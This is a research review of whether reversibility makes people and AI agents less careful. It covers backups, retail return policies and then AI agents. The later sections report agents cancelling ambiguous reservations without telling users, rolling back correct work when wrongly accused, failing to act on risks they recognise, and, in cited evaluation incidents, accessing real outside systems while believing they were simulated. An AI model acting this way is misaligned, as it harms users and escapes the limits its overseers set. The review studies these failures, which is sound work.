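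Renaud and Warkentin propose an app that gives people different signals about the level of risk and records what they do. A researcher could adapt this method to study undo by giving two groups the same shared folder, telling only one group that the system copies it every night, and recording how often people open a file to check it before deleting it. The system would copy the folder for both groups, so nobody would lose any work.

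### From antivirus software to backups

A search found no studies of whether people who use backups or version control take more risks with their files, or worry less about ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. Such studies may exist under other names. Renaud and Warkentin list backups among the subjects worth investigating, but they ask the reverse question of whether people whose antivirus software has recently caught ransomware would become less diligent about making backups.

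Findings about antivirus software apply only partly to undo, because antivirus software mainly prevents damage, while undo repairs it. A user with antivirus software still has good reason to fear an infection that gets through, but a user with a good backup has less reason to fear losing her files to it. The user with the backup is therefore more likely to become less careful, as Hoy and Polborn's model also suggests.

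Undo is also easier to notice than antivirus software. Renaud and Warkentin doubt that antivirus software meets Hedlund's condition that people must notice the protection, since it works mostly out of sight. People use undo constantly, so the antivirus studies may underestimate how much undo changes behaviour. A nightly backup is more like antivirus software, because it runs in the background and its owner may not need it for years.

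The closest parallel to undo in this literature is a bank refund. Renaud and Warkentin describe a study by Ruoti and colleagues in which people said they were more willing to use their credit cards online because the bank would refund fraudulent charges. Like a compensating action, the refund repairs the damage afterward, and the bank bears the cost. Renaud and Warkentin count the greater willingness as a benefit, since people did something useful that they would otherwise have been too cautious to try.

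They add that people who are wrong about the risks could come to real harm. A cardholder can read the bank's terms to see what it will refund, but the owner of a backup may have no document listing what it protects against. For example, ransomware attackers sometimes copy files before locking them, and restoring a backup doesn't delete those copies. Wash and Rader, whose work Renaud and Warkentin cite, found that many people were uninformed or misinformed about computer security and about how well their own precautions worked.

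## Do buyers think less when they can return or change their choice?

Like a bank refund, a shop's return policy lets people reverse a bad decision. Shops offer returns to millions of people and record what they order and send back, so researchers can measure the effects of returns better than those of most other kinds of undo. According to *Customers' perceptions of returning items purchased online*, anyone in the European Union who buys something online has 14 days to return it for any reason and get a full refund.

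*2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), a report by the American retailers' trade association, NRF, found that retailers expected customers to return 15.8 per cent of that year's sales, worth about $850 billion, and 19.3 per cent of online sales. The estimates came from 358 people who work in online retail at large companies. NRF produced the report with Happy Returns, which sells return services and so benefits when retailers worry about returns. NRF's figure for 2019 was 8.1 per cent of sales. The rise doesn't show that buyers became careless, since people also moved more of their shopping online, where they can't try things on.

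A generous return policy might lead people to buy more, to think less before they buy, or to be less pleased with what they keep. Suppose a woman sees a coat online and can't judge from the picture whether it would suit her. If she orders it to find out, she learns something she couldn't have learned by thinking longer. If she orders it without looking at the size chart, which would have shown that it was too small, she is being careless. If she keeps the coat but spends a month wondering whether to send it back, the policy has made her enjoy it less, however carefully she chose.

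### Buying more

Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016), in *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions*, combined the results of 21 papers. They distinguished five ways in which a policy can be generous. Minnema, Bijmolt and colleagues (2017), in *Managing Product Returns Within the Customer Value Framework*, set out the effects of each:

| Leniency in | What a lenient shop does | Purchases | Returns |
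|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Refunds the full price, with no restocking fee | More | No clear change |
| Effort | Doesn't insist on the receipt and original packaging | More | No clear change |
| Time | Allows a long deadline | No clear change | Fewer |
| Scope | Takes back sale items too | No clear change | More |
| Exchange | Gives cash, not just store credit or a swap | No clear change | Fewer |

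"No clear change" means that the researchers found no statistically significant effect, though a real one may still exist. For example, economic models predict that full refunds increase returns, and the combined results leaned that way. *Don't cut the tags off yet* (2016), a press release about the research, compares a full refund within 30 days with an 80 per cent refund within 60 days. The full refund is more likely to affect what people buy, while the longer deadline is more likely to affect what they send back.

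Overall, lenient policies increased purchases more than returns. People bought more when returning things was cheaper or easier, but not noticeably more when the recovery boundary was wider, meaning they had longer to decide or the shop also took back sale items. This looks like the inattention to limits that Dix and colleagues worried about in Word. But a buyer who expects to decide as soon as the parcel arrives has no use for a longer deadline, so she may have read the limits and had good reason to ignore them.

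The marketing researchers J. Andrew Petersen and V. Kumar tested a change of return policy on a retailer's customers. According to Minnema and colleagues, one of whom is Petersen, the retailer had accepted only faulty or wrongly delivered goods, then began to take back anything at any time. Customers returned more, but their purchases rose by a larger amount, and they referred more new customers. Janakiraman and Ordóñez (2012), in *Effect of effort and deadlines on consumer product returns*, instead report that returns fell in a field experiment by Petersen and Kumar. If both accounts describe the same experiment, the one Petersen helped write is more likely to be right.

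In their largest experiment, Petersen and Kumar divided 26,000 customers of a clothing retailer into five groups and marketed to each in a different way. For one group, they used a model that counted returns both as a cost and as something that makes customers feel safer about buying. After three years, according to strategy+business' *The Unexpected Benefits of Product Returns*, the firm had earned $1.83 million from that group, $1.25 million from the group it targeted in its usual way, and $1.22 million from customers who got no catalogues or emails. In *Measuring customer value?* (2015), Petersen and Kumar say that customers who see little risk in a wrong purchase "keep coming back". They may be right, but the experiment mainly compared ways of deciding whom to send marketing to. It shows that a retailer gains by taking account of returns in that decision, but not that it gains by making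 returns easier.

In an earlier study of a catalogue retailer, they found that customers who returned more went on to buy more. In their simulation, profit was highest when the return rate was about 13 per cent. Above that rate, the cost of returns outweighed the extra purchases. The best rate would differ for a shop with different goods or shipping costs, but the finding suggests that a retailer can have too few returns as well as too many.

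Much of the extra buying seems to be a useful way for customers to try products. One study cited by Minnema and colleagues estimated that being able to return women's shoes was worth $15 to the customer on each purchase. Customers new to a type of product also return more than experienced ones, as we would expect if they were learning what suits them. But some disappointed customers may have stopped buying that type of product, which would make the remaining customers seem to have learned more than they did.

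### Thinking less before ordering

Wood (2001), in *Remote purchase environments*, treats buying from a catalogue or website as two decisions, first whether to order and then whether to keep what arrives. Often the buyer learns what she most needs to know only after the order arrives, when she can feel the fabric or try on the shoes.

Wood developed this idea in her doctoral research, which the University of Florida's *UF Study* (1998) describes. She gave 120 marketing students shopping scenarios and asked them to predict what they would do. She also ran experiments in which people ordered real products from a catalogue. People were more likely to order, and spent less time deciding, when the return policy was lenient. They tended to think of the order as a trial rather than a purchase. Janakiraman and Ordóñez add that she found no difference in how long people deliberated once they had the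 product.

Wood's buyers thought less before ordering and, as far as she could measure, didn't make up for it after delivery. Of all the findings about shopping, this one most resembles carelessness. Thinking less before ordering makes sense if the useful information comes later, but then we would expect buyers to think more after delivery, much as people in the map task seem to have done some of their planning after they had acted.

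Buyers with a lenient return policy were less likely to return what they had ordered than buyers with a strict one, which seems to suggest that they didn't choose worse. However, they also expected the goods to be of higher quality and rated them higher on arrival. In the University of Florida account, Wood attributes this to people's tendency to see what they expect to see. A thin shirt may seem breathable to a buyer who trusts the shop and flimsy to one who doesn't. Few returns can therefore reflect either good choices or generous judgement. A researcher could separate the two by asking a year later how often each buyer had worn the shirt.

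Wood also thinks the wait for delivery matters, because in that time buyers forget they ordered on a trial basis, start looking forward to the parcel, and come to feel that they own the product. People tend to value things more once they own them, which economists call the endowment effect. Undoing something in a program involves no wait, so this part of her explanation probably doesn't apply to a writer who deletes a page to see how the document reads without it.

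Buyers with plenty of time may also put off deciding whether to keep or return a purchase. Janakiraman and Ordóñez let 276 students choose between an oddly shaped pen and a $3 gift card. Those who took the pen then learned they could exchange it for $3 in cash, some within two days and others within seven. Half had to fill in an online form first.

Of the students who had two days and no form to fill in, 22 per cent exchanged the pen, compared with 3 to 6 per cent in each of the other three groups. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so 22 per cent is only about eight students, and the exact size of the gap is unreliable. But longer deadlines also reduced returns in the combined results of the 21 papers. The usual explanation is that people with more time postpone the decision, then forget about it or grow fond of the product. If people treat a computer's trash can the same way, some will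 put off restoring a file until the system has permanently deleted it.

### Liking the choice less

Being free to change a choice can make a person less happy with it, even if she chose carefully. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) describes a photography course in which Harvard students each printed two of their own pictures and had to give one away. The researchers told some students they could swap the prints within the next few days, and told others the choice was final. They then measured how much more each student liked the print she had kept than the one she had given up.

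Over the next few days, students whose choice was final grew fonder of their print than students who could still swap. About six days after the chance to swap had passed, the gap remained but fell just short of statistical significance. Only one student had asked to swap. Gilbert and Ebert asked other students to predict how they would feel, and these students did not expect the option to swap to make any difference.

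Gilbert and Ebert explain that people make the best of what they can't change. Someone who has bought a small sports car and can't return it may tell herself that it feels like a space capsule. A buyer who can still return it is more likely to keep noticing how cramped it is.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the photography experiment. Students knew before they chose whether they would be able to swap, so those who could may have liked their prints less because they had chosen less carefully. In a second experiment, students picked one of two art posters to take home and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange it during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, and students who could exchange it did not. The option can't have made anyone choose less carefully, because nobody knew about it when choosing.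 Most people who read a description of both versions of this experiment still said they would prefer the one that allowed exchanges.

However, these experiments were small, with only 25 students in the first and 29 in the second for the comparison of actual feelings. Both main results were only just statistically significant, and such effects often shrink when researchers repeat the experiment with more people. The students were also choosing between things they had received free, and the posters were only their third and fourth favourites out of nine.

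The findings also seem to conflict with Wood's, since her buyers rated products more highly when they could return them. Those buyers may have taken a generous return policy as a sign of quality, because a shop that sells poor products can't afford to take them all back. The photography course had no seller, so its students had no such sign. They also knew that one particular print was still in a drawer, which may be more distracting than the option of a refund.

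Lower satisfaction is a drawback distinct from both carelessness and useful experimentation, and students apparently experienced it without using the option to change their choice. The earlier model of who bears the consequences of mistakes leaves it out. It may matter less for someone with saved versions of a document, because a writer can revise a draft she dislikes, while a student can't improve a finished print by finding fault with it.

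### Ordering several sizes to keep one

Some shoppers order the same shoes in two sizes, planning to return one pair. Retailers call this bracketing. In the NRF survey, 36 per cent of shoppers, and 53 per cent of those aged 18 to 30, said they had done it in the past year. The survey included only people who had returned an online purchase in the past 12 months, so bracketing is probably less common among shoppers as a whole. Retailers estimated that 23 per cent of purchases, and 26 per cent of clothing and shoe purchases, included a bracketed item.

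Younger shoppers also return more of what they buy. Those aged 18 to 30 reported returning 7.7 of about 30 online purchases in a year, or roughly a quarter, and baby boomers 4.8 of about 33, or roughly 15 per cent.

A buyer who brackets, ordering two sizes of a shoe and returning one, doesn't have to work out her size beforehand, but she may also choose better by trying on both pairs than by studying a chart. For her, it is a well-designed experiment that is easy to undo. She understands the return policy and hasn't forgotten anything. The only thing she has no reason to consider is that one return is now certain and the shop may have to pay for it.

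Another kind of return is wardrobing, in which a buyer wears something and then returns it for a refund. In the survey, 27 per cent of shoppers admitted to it. The buyer is using the return policy to borrow clothes for free, and may have thought about it carefully. Minnema and colleagues cite an economic model in which shops should make returns more of a hassle when buyers can get most of a product's benefit in a short time.

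### Who pays, and what fees change

A buyer who returns a pair of shoes loses a few minutes and sometimes the postage. The shop loses the sale, often pays the return shipping, and has to repackage the shoes before reselling them. If it raises prices to cover these costs, customers who never return anything help pay for those who do.

Suppose returning a pair of shoes costs the buyer £3 in time and trouble and costs the shop £12. If she orders without checking her size, there is a 40 per cent chance that she will return them. Measuring her feet and reading the reviews would cut this to 20 per cent, but she puts the effort of doing so at £2. Checking would save her only 60p on average, so she doesn't bother. It would also save the shop £2.40 on average, so her decision leaves the two of them £1 worse off in total.

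A return fee of £8 makes checking worth the trouble, because a return now costs her £11 and checking saves her £2.20 on average. But the fee also raises the expected cost of ordering from £1.20 to £4.20, including the trouble of checking, so a buyer who was only curious about the shoes may not order them at all. The fee can therefore discourage useful trial as well as carelessness.

Nevertheless, 72 per cent of retailers in the NRF survey said they had started charging for at least one way of returning goods in the past 12 months, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Their most common reasons were the rising costs of processing and shipping. Only 31 per cent of those that charged put discouraging returns among their top two reasons, so most seem to have been trying to recover costs rather than change how people shop.

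Fifty-three per cent of retailers said that return fees had lowered their return rate, while 47 per cent reported more complaints, 37 per cent reported losing customers and 24 per cent reported lower sales. These are managers' impressions, not comparisons with similar shops that charged nothing, and managers disagreed about some effects. For example, 42 per cent said that fraud had fallen, while 44 per cent said it had risen. Among shoppers, 57 per cent said they had at some point stopped buying from a retailer because it began to charge for returns, up from 40 per cent in 2024.

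Janakiraman and colleagues combined 21 papers, and their results are less favourable to fees than the managers' views. Full refunds increased purchases and had no clear effect on returns, which suggests that a restocking fee mainly stops people from ordering. If so, fees discourage trial more than carelessness. How a shop applies the fee also matters. In research by Bower and Maxham, described by Minnema and colleagues, customers who had returned something free of charge went on to spend 158 to 457 per cent more at the shop. Customers who had to pay because the shop considered the return their own fault, and who thought this unfair, spent 75 to 100 per cent less.

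Shops can also help people choose better before they order. Among retailers that deal with bracketing, 41 per cent had added more sizing information, while 33 per cent had charged for return shipping. Only some kinds of information reduce returns. In a study that Minnema and colleagues review, a zoom feature that showed details of the fabric reduced returns. Photographs of models wearing the clothes increased both purchases and returns, and sales after returns fell. The reviewers think the zoom gave buyers facts, while the photographs gave some of them unrealistic expectations.

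## Do AI agents act more boldly when they expect mistakes to be reversible?

Shoppers take less care over an order they can return, because care takes time. An AI agent doesn't have that reason to be careless, but it might still act differently when mistakes are reversible, because of its instructions or habits from its training.

At each step, the language model behind an agent generates the next action from its instructions, descriptions of its tools and the results so far. The agent may therefore ask the user before deleting something if the tool's description warns that deletion is permanent, but delete it without asking if the description mentions a restore command. Here, an agent "believes" there is a backup if its instructions mention one or its written reasoning assumes one.

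An agent could be careless out of habit, without believing that its mistakes are reversible. Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt a task many times and reinforcing whatever led to success. Each attempt uses a fresh copy of the files, so damage doesn't carry over to the next one. Unless developers penalise the damage in scoring, training does nothing to discourage it, and the agent may learn to act without checking much. This is conjecture, but if it is right, an agent would be careless with real files even when told that no backup existed.

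### What rollback does for an agent's results

Most researchers who let agents roll back their actions measure how many tasks the agents complete. If an agent in a simulated laboratory uses up the only sample of a substance, advice to be more careful won't bring the sample back, and everything the agent tries afterwards has to start without it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint of both the environment and the agent's own context before every action. From time to time, or when the agent asks for help, a reviewer decides whether the current attempt is still promising. If it isn't, the system returns to the latest checkpoint that avoids the cause of the failure.

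The system also keeps notes across the rollback about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. The notes leave out where the agent was and what it was holding, because those details are no longer true after the rollback.

Yu and colleagues tested three language models on simulated household chores, simulated science experiments, and questions that require tools and files. They compared their system with an agent that had no recovery method and with GA-Rollback, a rollback method from 2025. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

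| Language model | No recovery | GA-Rollback | Rollback with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9 | 70.0 | 76.5 |

GA-Rollback did worse than no recovery with two of the three models, although it rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for the new system. So being able to roll back helps only if the agent does it at the right time and returns to the right place. Yu and colleagues prove that an agent that can return to any checkpoint can do at least as well as one with fewer options, but the proof assumes the agent picks the best one, and real agents often choose badly.

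The notes mattered as much as the rollback. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the agent succeeded 67.9 per cent of the time with neither, 69.4 per cent with rollback alone, 70.5 per cent with notes alone and 76.8 per cent with both. The gains from rollback alone and notes alone are small enough to be due to chance, but the gain from both together is more than twice their sum. Saved versions may have helped the Yahoo! Pipes students in the same two ways.

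None of this shows whether the agents became less careful. They could do no lasting damage in these simulated worlds, and if having a rollback made an agent act more rashly, the only sign would have been a few more rollbacks.

Carelessness would matter more when agents repair live software. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that detect, diagnose and fix failures in cloud services. If a fix fails, the system can return the service to a safe state and try something else. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks. The earlier agents differed from it in other ways too, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of undoing and retrying. The review also classifies the result as benchmark evidence, which is weaker than evidence from a company's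 live systems.

An agent can also use rollback carelessly. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines what agents do when a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. Agents often gave in and rolled back or deleted correct work. The paper also tests a written rule that the agent must find new evidence in the files before reversing any work it had already verified. Across two models, this rule cut the paper's measure of over-correction from 41.9 to 13.2. Blocking destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut it to 11.9.

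The block was bound to reduce the damage, since it stopped the commands that caused it. More surprisingly, a written rule did almost as well, even though every command was still available. These agents evidently took account of what their instructions said about reversing work. But the rule and the block only changed what an agent had to do before it reversed something, not what it believed about getting the work back.

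### An experiment with permanent and reversible actions

One experiment did change what agents were told about undo. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations were in that name. The agents could search and open the records and cancel a reservation. In the cancelling tool's description, the researchers normally told agents that the action was permanent. For 13 agents, they also ran a version in which they told agents that the action could be undone at any time, and they supplied a tool to undo it. They ran each of these agents 80 times under each condition, using 16 different requests.

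In one condition, the search listed both Sophia Silvas, but the user had first asked the agent to cancel a reservation for someone with a unique name. Four agents acted on the ambiguous request more often when cancelling was reversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another condition, the search returned only the first match, as noted in its description. Three agents acted more often in this condition when cancelling was reversible, by 29 to 38 points.

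Only a few of the 13 agents became bolder, but most of the others had little room to. When only one match was shown, nine of the 13 already acted in at least 94 per cent of runs with the permanent tool. Only four could have increased that rate by 29 percentage points or more, and three of them did. When both matches were listed, nine agents could have increased their rate by at least 21 points, and four did. Agents that were cautious about permanent actions therefore often became bolder when told they could undo them, which is risk compensation.

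Acting more often may be sensible when the action is reversible. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act on an uncertain assumption if it has checked the records, has asked the user, or tells the user about the doubt while the action is still reversible. The agents mostly did not tell the user. In one condition, the search results showed one reservation but indicated that two existed. Twelve agents acted in at least some runs, and 11 of them mentioned the other reservation in no more than half of those runs.

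This silence matters because a user can't undo a mistake she doesn't know about. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong reservation 10 times a month when cancelling is permanent and 20 times when it is reversible. The restore tool always works, but the agent mentions its doubts in only half the cases, and customers don't notice the other mistakes until they reach the airport. The actual recovery rate is therefore 50 per cent, and ten wrong cancellations a month still stand, as many as when cancelling was permanent.

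The researchers changed the description and added the restore tool together, so they can't say which affected the agents. They also never told agents that an action could be undone when it couldn't. The agents worked with invented records and a one-sentence instruction about their role. The researchers did not run this experiment on the study's newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. When actions were permanent and a search revealed a second reservation, these models looked at both reservations every time and never cancelled either. After one such search, Opus 5.5 asked the user which reservation she meant and told her that "cancelling can't be undone." This suggests that it considered permanence, though a stated reason doesn't prove what produced a decision.

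The newest models were also cautious only when there was a sign that something was wrong. When the search returned one reservation and no hint of another, they cancelled it in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even though cancelling was permanent according to the tool's description. They had no reason to be suspicious, so this is a flaw in the search tool more than in the agents. But any experiment on backups would need tasks in which a careful agent could discover the danger.

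### Whether agents act on the risks they know about

A warning affects an agent's actions only if the agent applies it at the right moment. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 situations in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered. The models recognised the risk more than 98 per cent of the time when asked about a short description of the action, and 60 to 88 per cent of the time when they read a full record of an agent taking it. When the researchers put them in the agent's place just before the risky step, they behaved safely in only 5 to 26 per cent of cases.

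The last figures probably understate how safe these models were in general, because Tang and colleagues chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong and counted only a perfect safety score as a pass. They also used language models to simulate the tools and judge the results, and the agents they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. But the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in more capable models.

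Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap. Most agents could correctly report that two reservations matched when asked only that, yet most of those agents still cancelled one in at least a quarter of runs. More reasoning helped at least one model. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8 to 95 per cent, and reduced the share in which it cancelled a reservation from 95 to 3 per cent.

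Many agents acted boldly even when their actions were permanent, so believing they could undo an action could add little to their boldness. An agent told exactly what its backup leaves out may still be careless with those things, because it may know the limits but fail to act on them.

Explicit instructions help, but they can make an agent too cautious. In Tang and colleagues' test, a prompt with safety guidelines raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 18 to 55 per cent, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 5 to 17 per cent. Zhao and colleagues added a short instruction not to choose for the user when a description fits more than one record. When the search showed one reservation but stated that there were two, the instruction cut the share of runs in which agents acted from 54 to 9 per cent. But with the instruction, 16 of the 36 agents acted in at most a quarter of the runs in which only one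 reservation existed and the request was clear.

### False beliefs about what is reversible or real

An agent can be wrong about whether an action can be undone because its tools are poorly described. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software, which lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels don't show whether a user can restore the earlier state, who may do so or for how long. Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels of 481 tools into their own five classes of reversibility, and the results differed from their draft ratings for 118 tools.

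In 85 of those cases, the label made the tool look less reversible than the draft rating did, so an agent that relied on it would have been too careful. In 33 cases, about 7 per cent of the tools, the label made the tool look more reversible. The draft ratings may overstate how reversible the tools are, so the share of labels that encourage false confidence could be higher.

The best evidence from real systems about agents with false beliefs involves models that believed they were in a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, in three incidents, in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece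 of information, and they were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests, the internet was available, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but continued each time, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered, and its actions affected 15 real systems. A newer research model assumed for most of its run that its targets were simulated, but stopped when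 it found evidence that one was real.

Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, and two of the three did so in a single run. The models were also instructed to attack something, so the runs can't separate the effect of the false belief from that of the assignment. Anthropic thinks a correct statement about internet access might have changed what the models did. The rate of six runs in 141,006 also doesn't measure how often false beliefs lead to harm, because in most runs a model may never have come across a real system.

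An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation resembles one that wrongly believes its actions can be undone, because both expect no lasting harm. But the agent that believes in undo still has reasons to watch for damage, report it and reverse it, whereas the agent that thinks nothing is real has no damage to look for. An agent can also come across signs that a supposed simulation is real while it works, as all three models did. But a broken backup usually looks exactly like a working one until somebody tries to restore from it, so even an agent as alert as the research model might not notice the problem until too late.

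Telling agents that nothing is real doesn't always make them bolder. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which two agents were running out of energy and could either share it or attack each other. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials under the ordinary instructions, but in only 16.7 per cent when the instructions described the situation as a game. The percentages suggest only about six trials under each set of instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials either way. GPT-4o may have attacked less because survival matters less in a game, which leaves less to gain from attacking. Undo makes mistakes less harmful without reducing the reward for success, so it gives agents a clearer reason to be bold.

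### Agents that bear the cost of care

The goal a developer sets can give an agent a stake in how careful it is. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested what happens when being careful lowers one agent's reward but benefits another. Each agent in the game chose among options, one of which was secretly unsafe. Only the other agent could find out which one, and to do so it had to accept a penalty and give up a reward of 0.35 for its own work.

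In one version, a script played the partner, and success was worth 1 point in total, divided between the two agents. If an agent's share of that point was α and the price of the information was k, it gained by paying only if

α > 0.35 + k.

At a price of 0.10, the agent therefore gained from paying only if its share was more than 45 per cent. A smaller share created moral hazard, because paying still benefited the pair as a whole but left the agent worse off.

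GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It never paid when its share was slightly too small to make paying worthwhile, and always paid when its share was slightly larger. Nemotron-3 Ultra did nearly the same. But Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where paying left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some explanations, they prioritized protecting the other agent from the unsafe option.

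Fable 5 was less generous when the other agent was also a language model making its own choices. It paid in 55.6 per cent of games when the information was free and in 5.6 per cent when the information cost 0.15. How considerate a model is in one setting therefore does not reliably predict how considerate it will be in another.

The game contains no undo, and its instructions gave every payoff in numbers, which an agent cleaning up a company's files would not normally have. But some agents in the game took less care on another's behalf when their instructions rewarded them for it. The moral hazard that Bhatia and Neuman described lies with developers, who choose how cautious an agent should be. An agent could acquire the same incentive if its developer scored it on the number of tasks it finished and left another team to deal with the rollbacks.

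### The missing test of belief in a backup

A search found no experiment in which researchers told agents a backup existed and then counted their destructive actions. Zhao and colleagues came closest, but they tested whether agents guessed between records, not whether they deleted or overwrote anything.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask an agent to free up space on a simulated company server that holds some worthless files and some important ones, with clues inside the files that a careful agent could find. They would tell some agents that the system backs up the server every hour, and others that it has no backup. A third group would get a sentence about something irrelevant, such as the server's location, to show what agents do when nobody mentions backups. The researchers would count the important files each agent deleted, the files it opened first and the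 deletions it reported to the user.

Researchers wouldn't need separate runs to study a backup that fails, provided that the agent can't test the backup itself. The agent would behave the same way whether or not the backup worked, so they could add up the losses from the same runs twice, once as if every deleted file were restored and once as if none were. The difference would be the extra loss when the agent wrongly believes the backup works.

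The agent should also be able to do things the backup doesn't cover, such as emailing a client or deleting files on a second server that the sentence about the backup doesn't mention. If agents told about the backup also did these things more boldly, their boldness would have spread beyond what the backup can restore. Dix and colleagues' argument includes this spread, which nobody has tested on people either.

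If agents deleted as many important files when told there was no backup as when told there was one, the backup would not be making them less careful. They might be following habits from training, or not applying what they had read. Repeating the test at a higher reasoning effort would help separate these explanations, because an agent that had overlooked the sentence about the backup might take it into account when it reasoned for longer.

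Serious mistakes may be rare, so it can take many runs to detect a change in how often they happen. If agents deleted something important in 10 per cent of runs without a backup and 30 per cent with one, about 60 runs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent would take about 700 in each group. With 80 runs per condition, Zhao and colleagues could detect large changes like the ones they report, but could easily miss a modest increase that would matter to a company whose agents delete files thousands of times a day.

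## Do people check an AI agent less when its work can be rolled back?

An agent that takes risks does less damage if someone checks its work in time. So it matters whether the people who use agents also become less careful when they know they can undo changes, as the Yahoo! Pipes students did when they had saved versions.

Companies that sell coding agents encourage users to rely on undo. *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously*, Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of checkpoints, told users they could "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks" because they could always return to an earlier state of their code. It also notes that checkpoints cover only the agent's own edits.

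Rubrik sells backup and recovery software, so it profits when companies worry about what agents might break. Its *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025) introduces a tool that reverses agents' changes, under the heading "Let Agents Move Fast. Rewind When They Go Too Far." Rubrik argues that customers should not lock agents down, because agents need broad access to be productive. But Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, told IT Brew for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

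These are sales messages, so they show how the companies want people to use undo, not how people actually use it. Some users may trust undo too little. IT Brew recounts how a Replit agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025 and told him that nobody could restore it, but the company recovered it from checkpoints.

The makers of agents may relax as well, as Bhatia and Neuman warned. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) had already raised the same concern.

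### How often agents act without approval

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use this option. According to The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

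The gradual rise has several possible explanations that don't involve undo. The study's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes the rise to "a steady accumulation of trust" and adds that some users may simply be adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent has served well.

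Independent data show that users who let agents write the code still object to much of it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns and responded to about 46 per cent with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure. They did so about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code (vibe coding) as when they wrote some of it themselves.

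Everyone in this sample had installed a tool that records agent sessions and links them to saved versions of the code. The researchers therefore had no comparison group that was unable to roll back an agent's work.

Anthropic published later figures in August 2026, while arguing that an automated check should replace most requests for approval. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of individual requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A high approval rate does not prove that people aren't reading the requests, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them if only one in a hundred deserved refusal. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans used the automated check by default, so figures from after that date will be weaker evidence of what users choose.

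Studies of how carefully programmers check an agent's code have produced very different results, depending on whom they cover. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 professionals, 9 of whom carefully reviewed every change. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) drew on informal sources, and in 36 per cent of the 132 instances it classified, people had accepted the agent's code without checking it. The professionals may have been more careful because they knew somebody was watching, and people who write about vibe coding online may not be typical.

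### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence about checking comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before the author merges it into the shared code.

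Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of this increase was due to AI. He et al. compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Total volume at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
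|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

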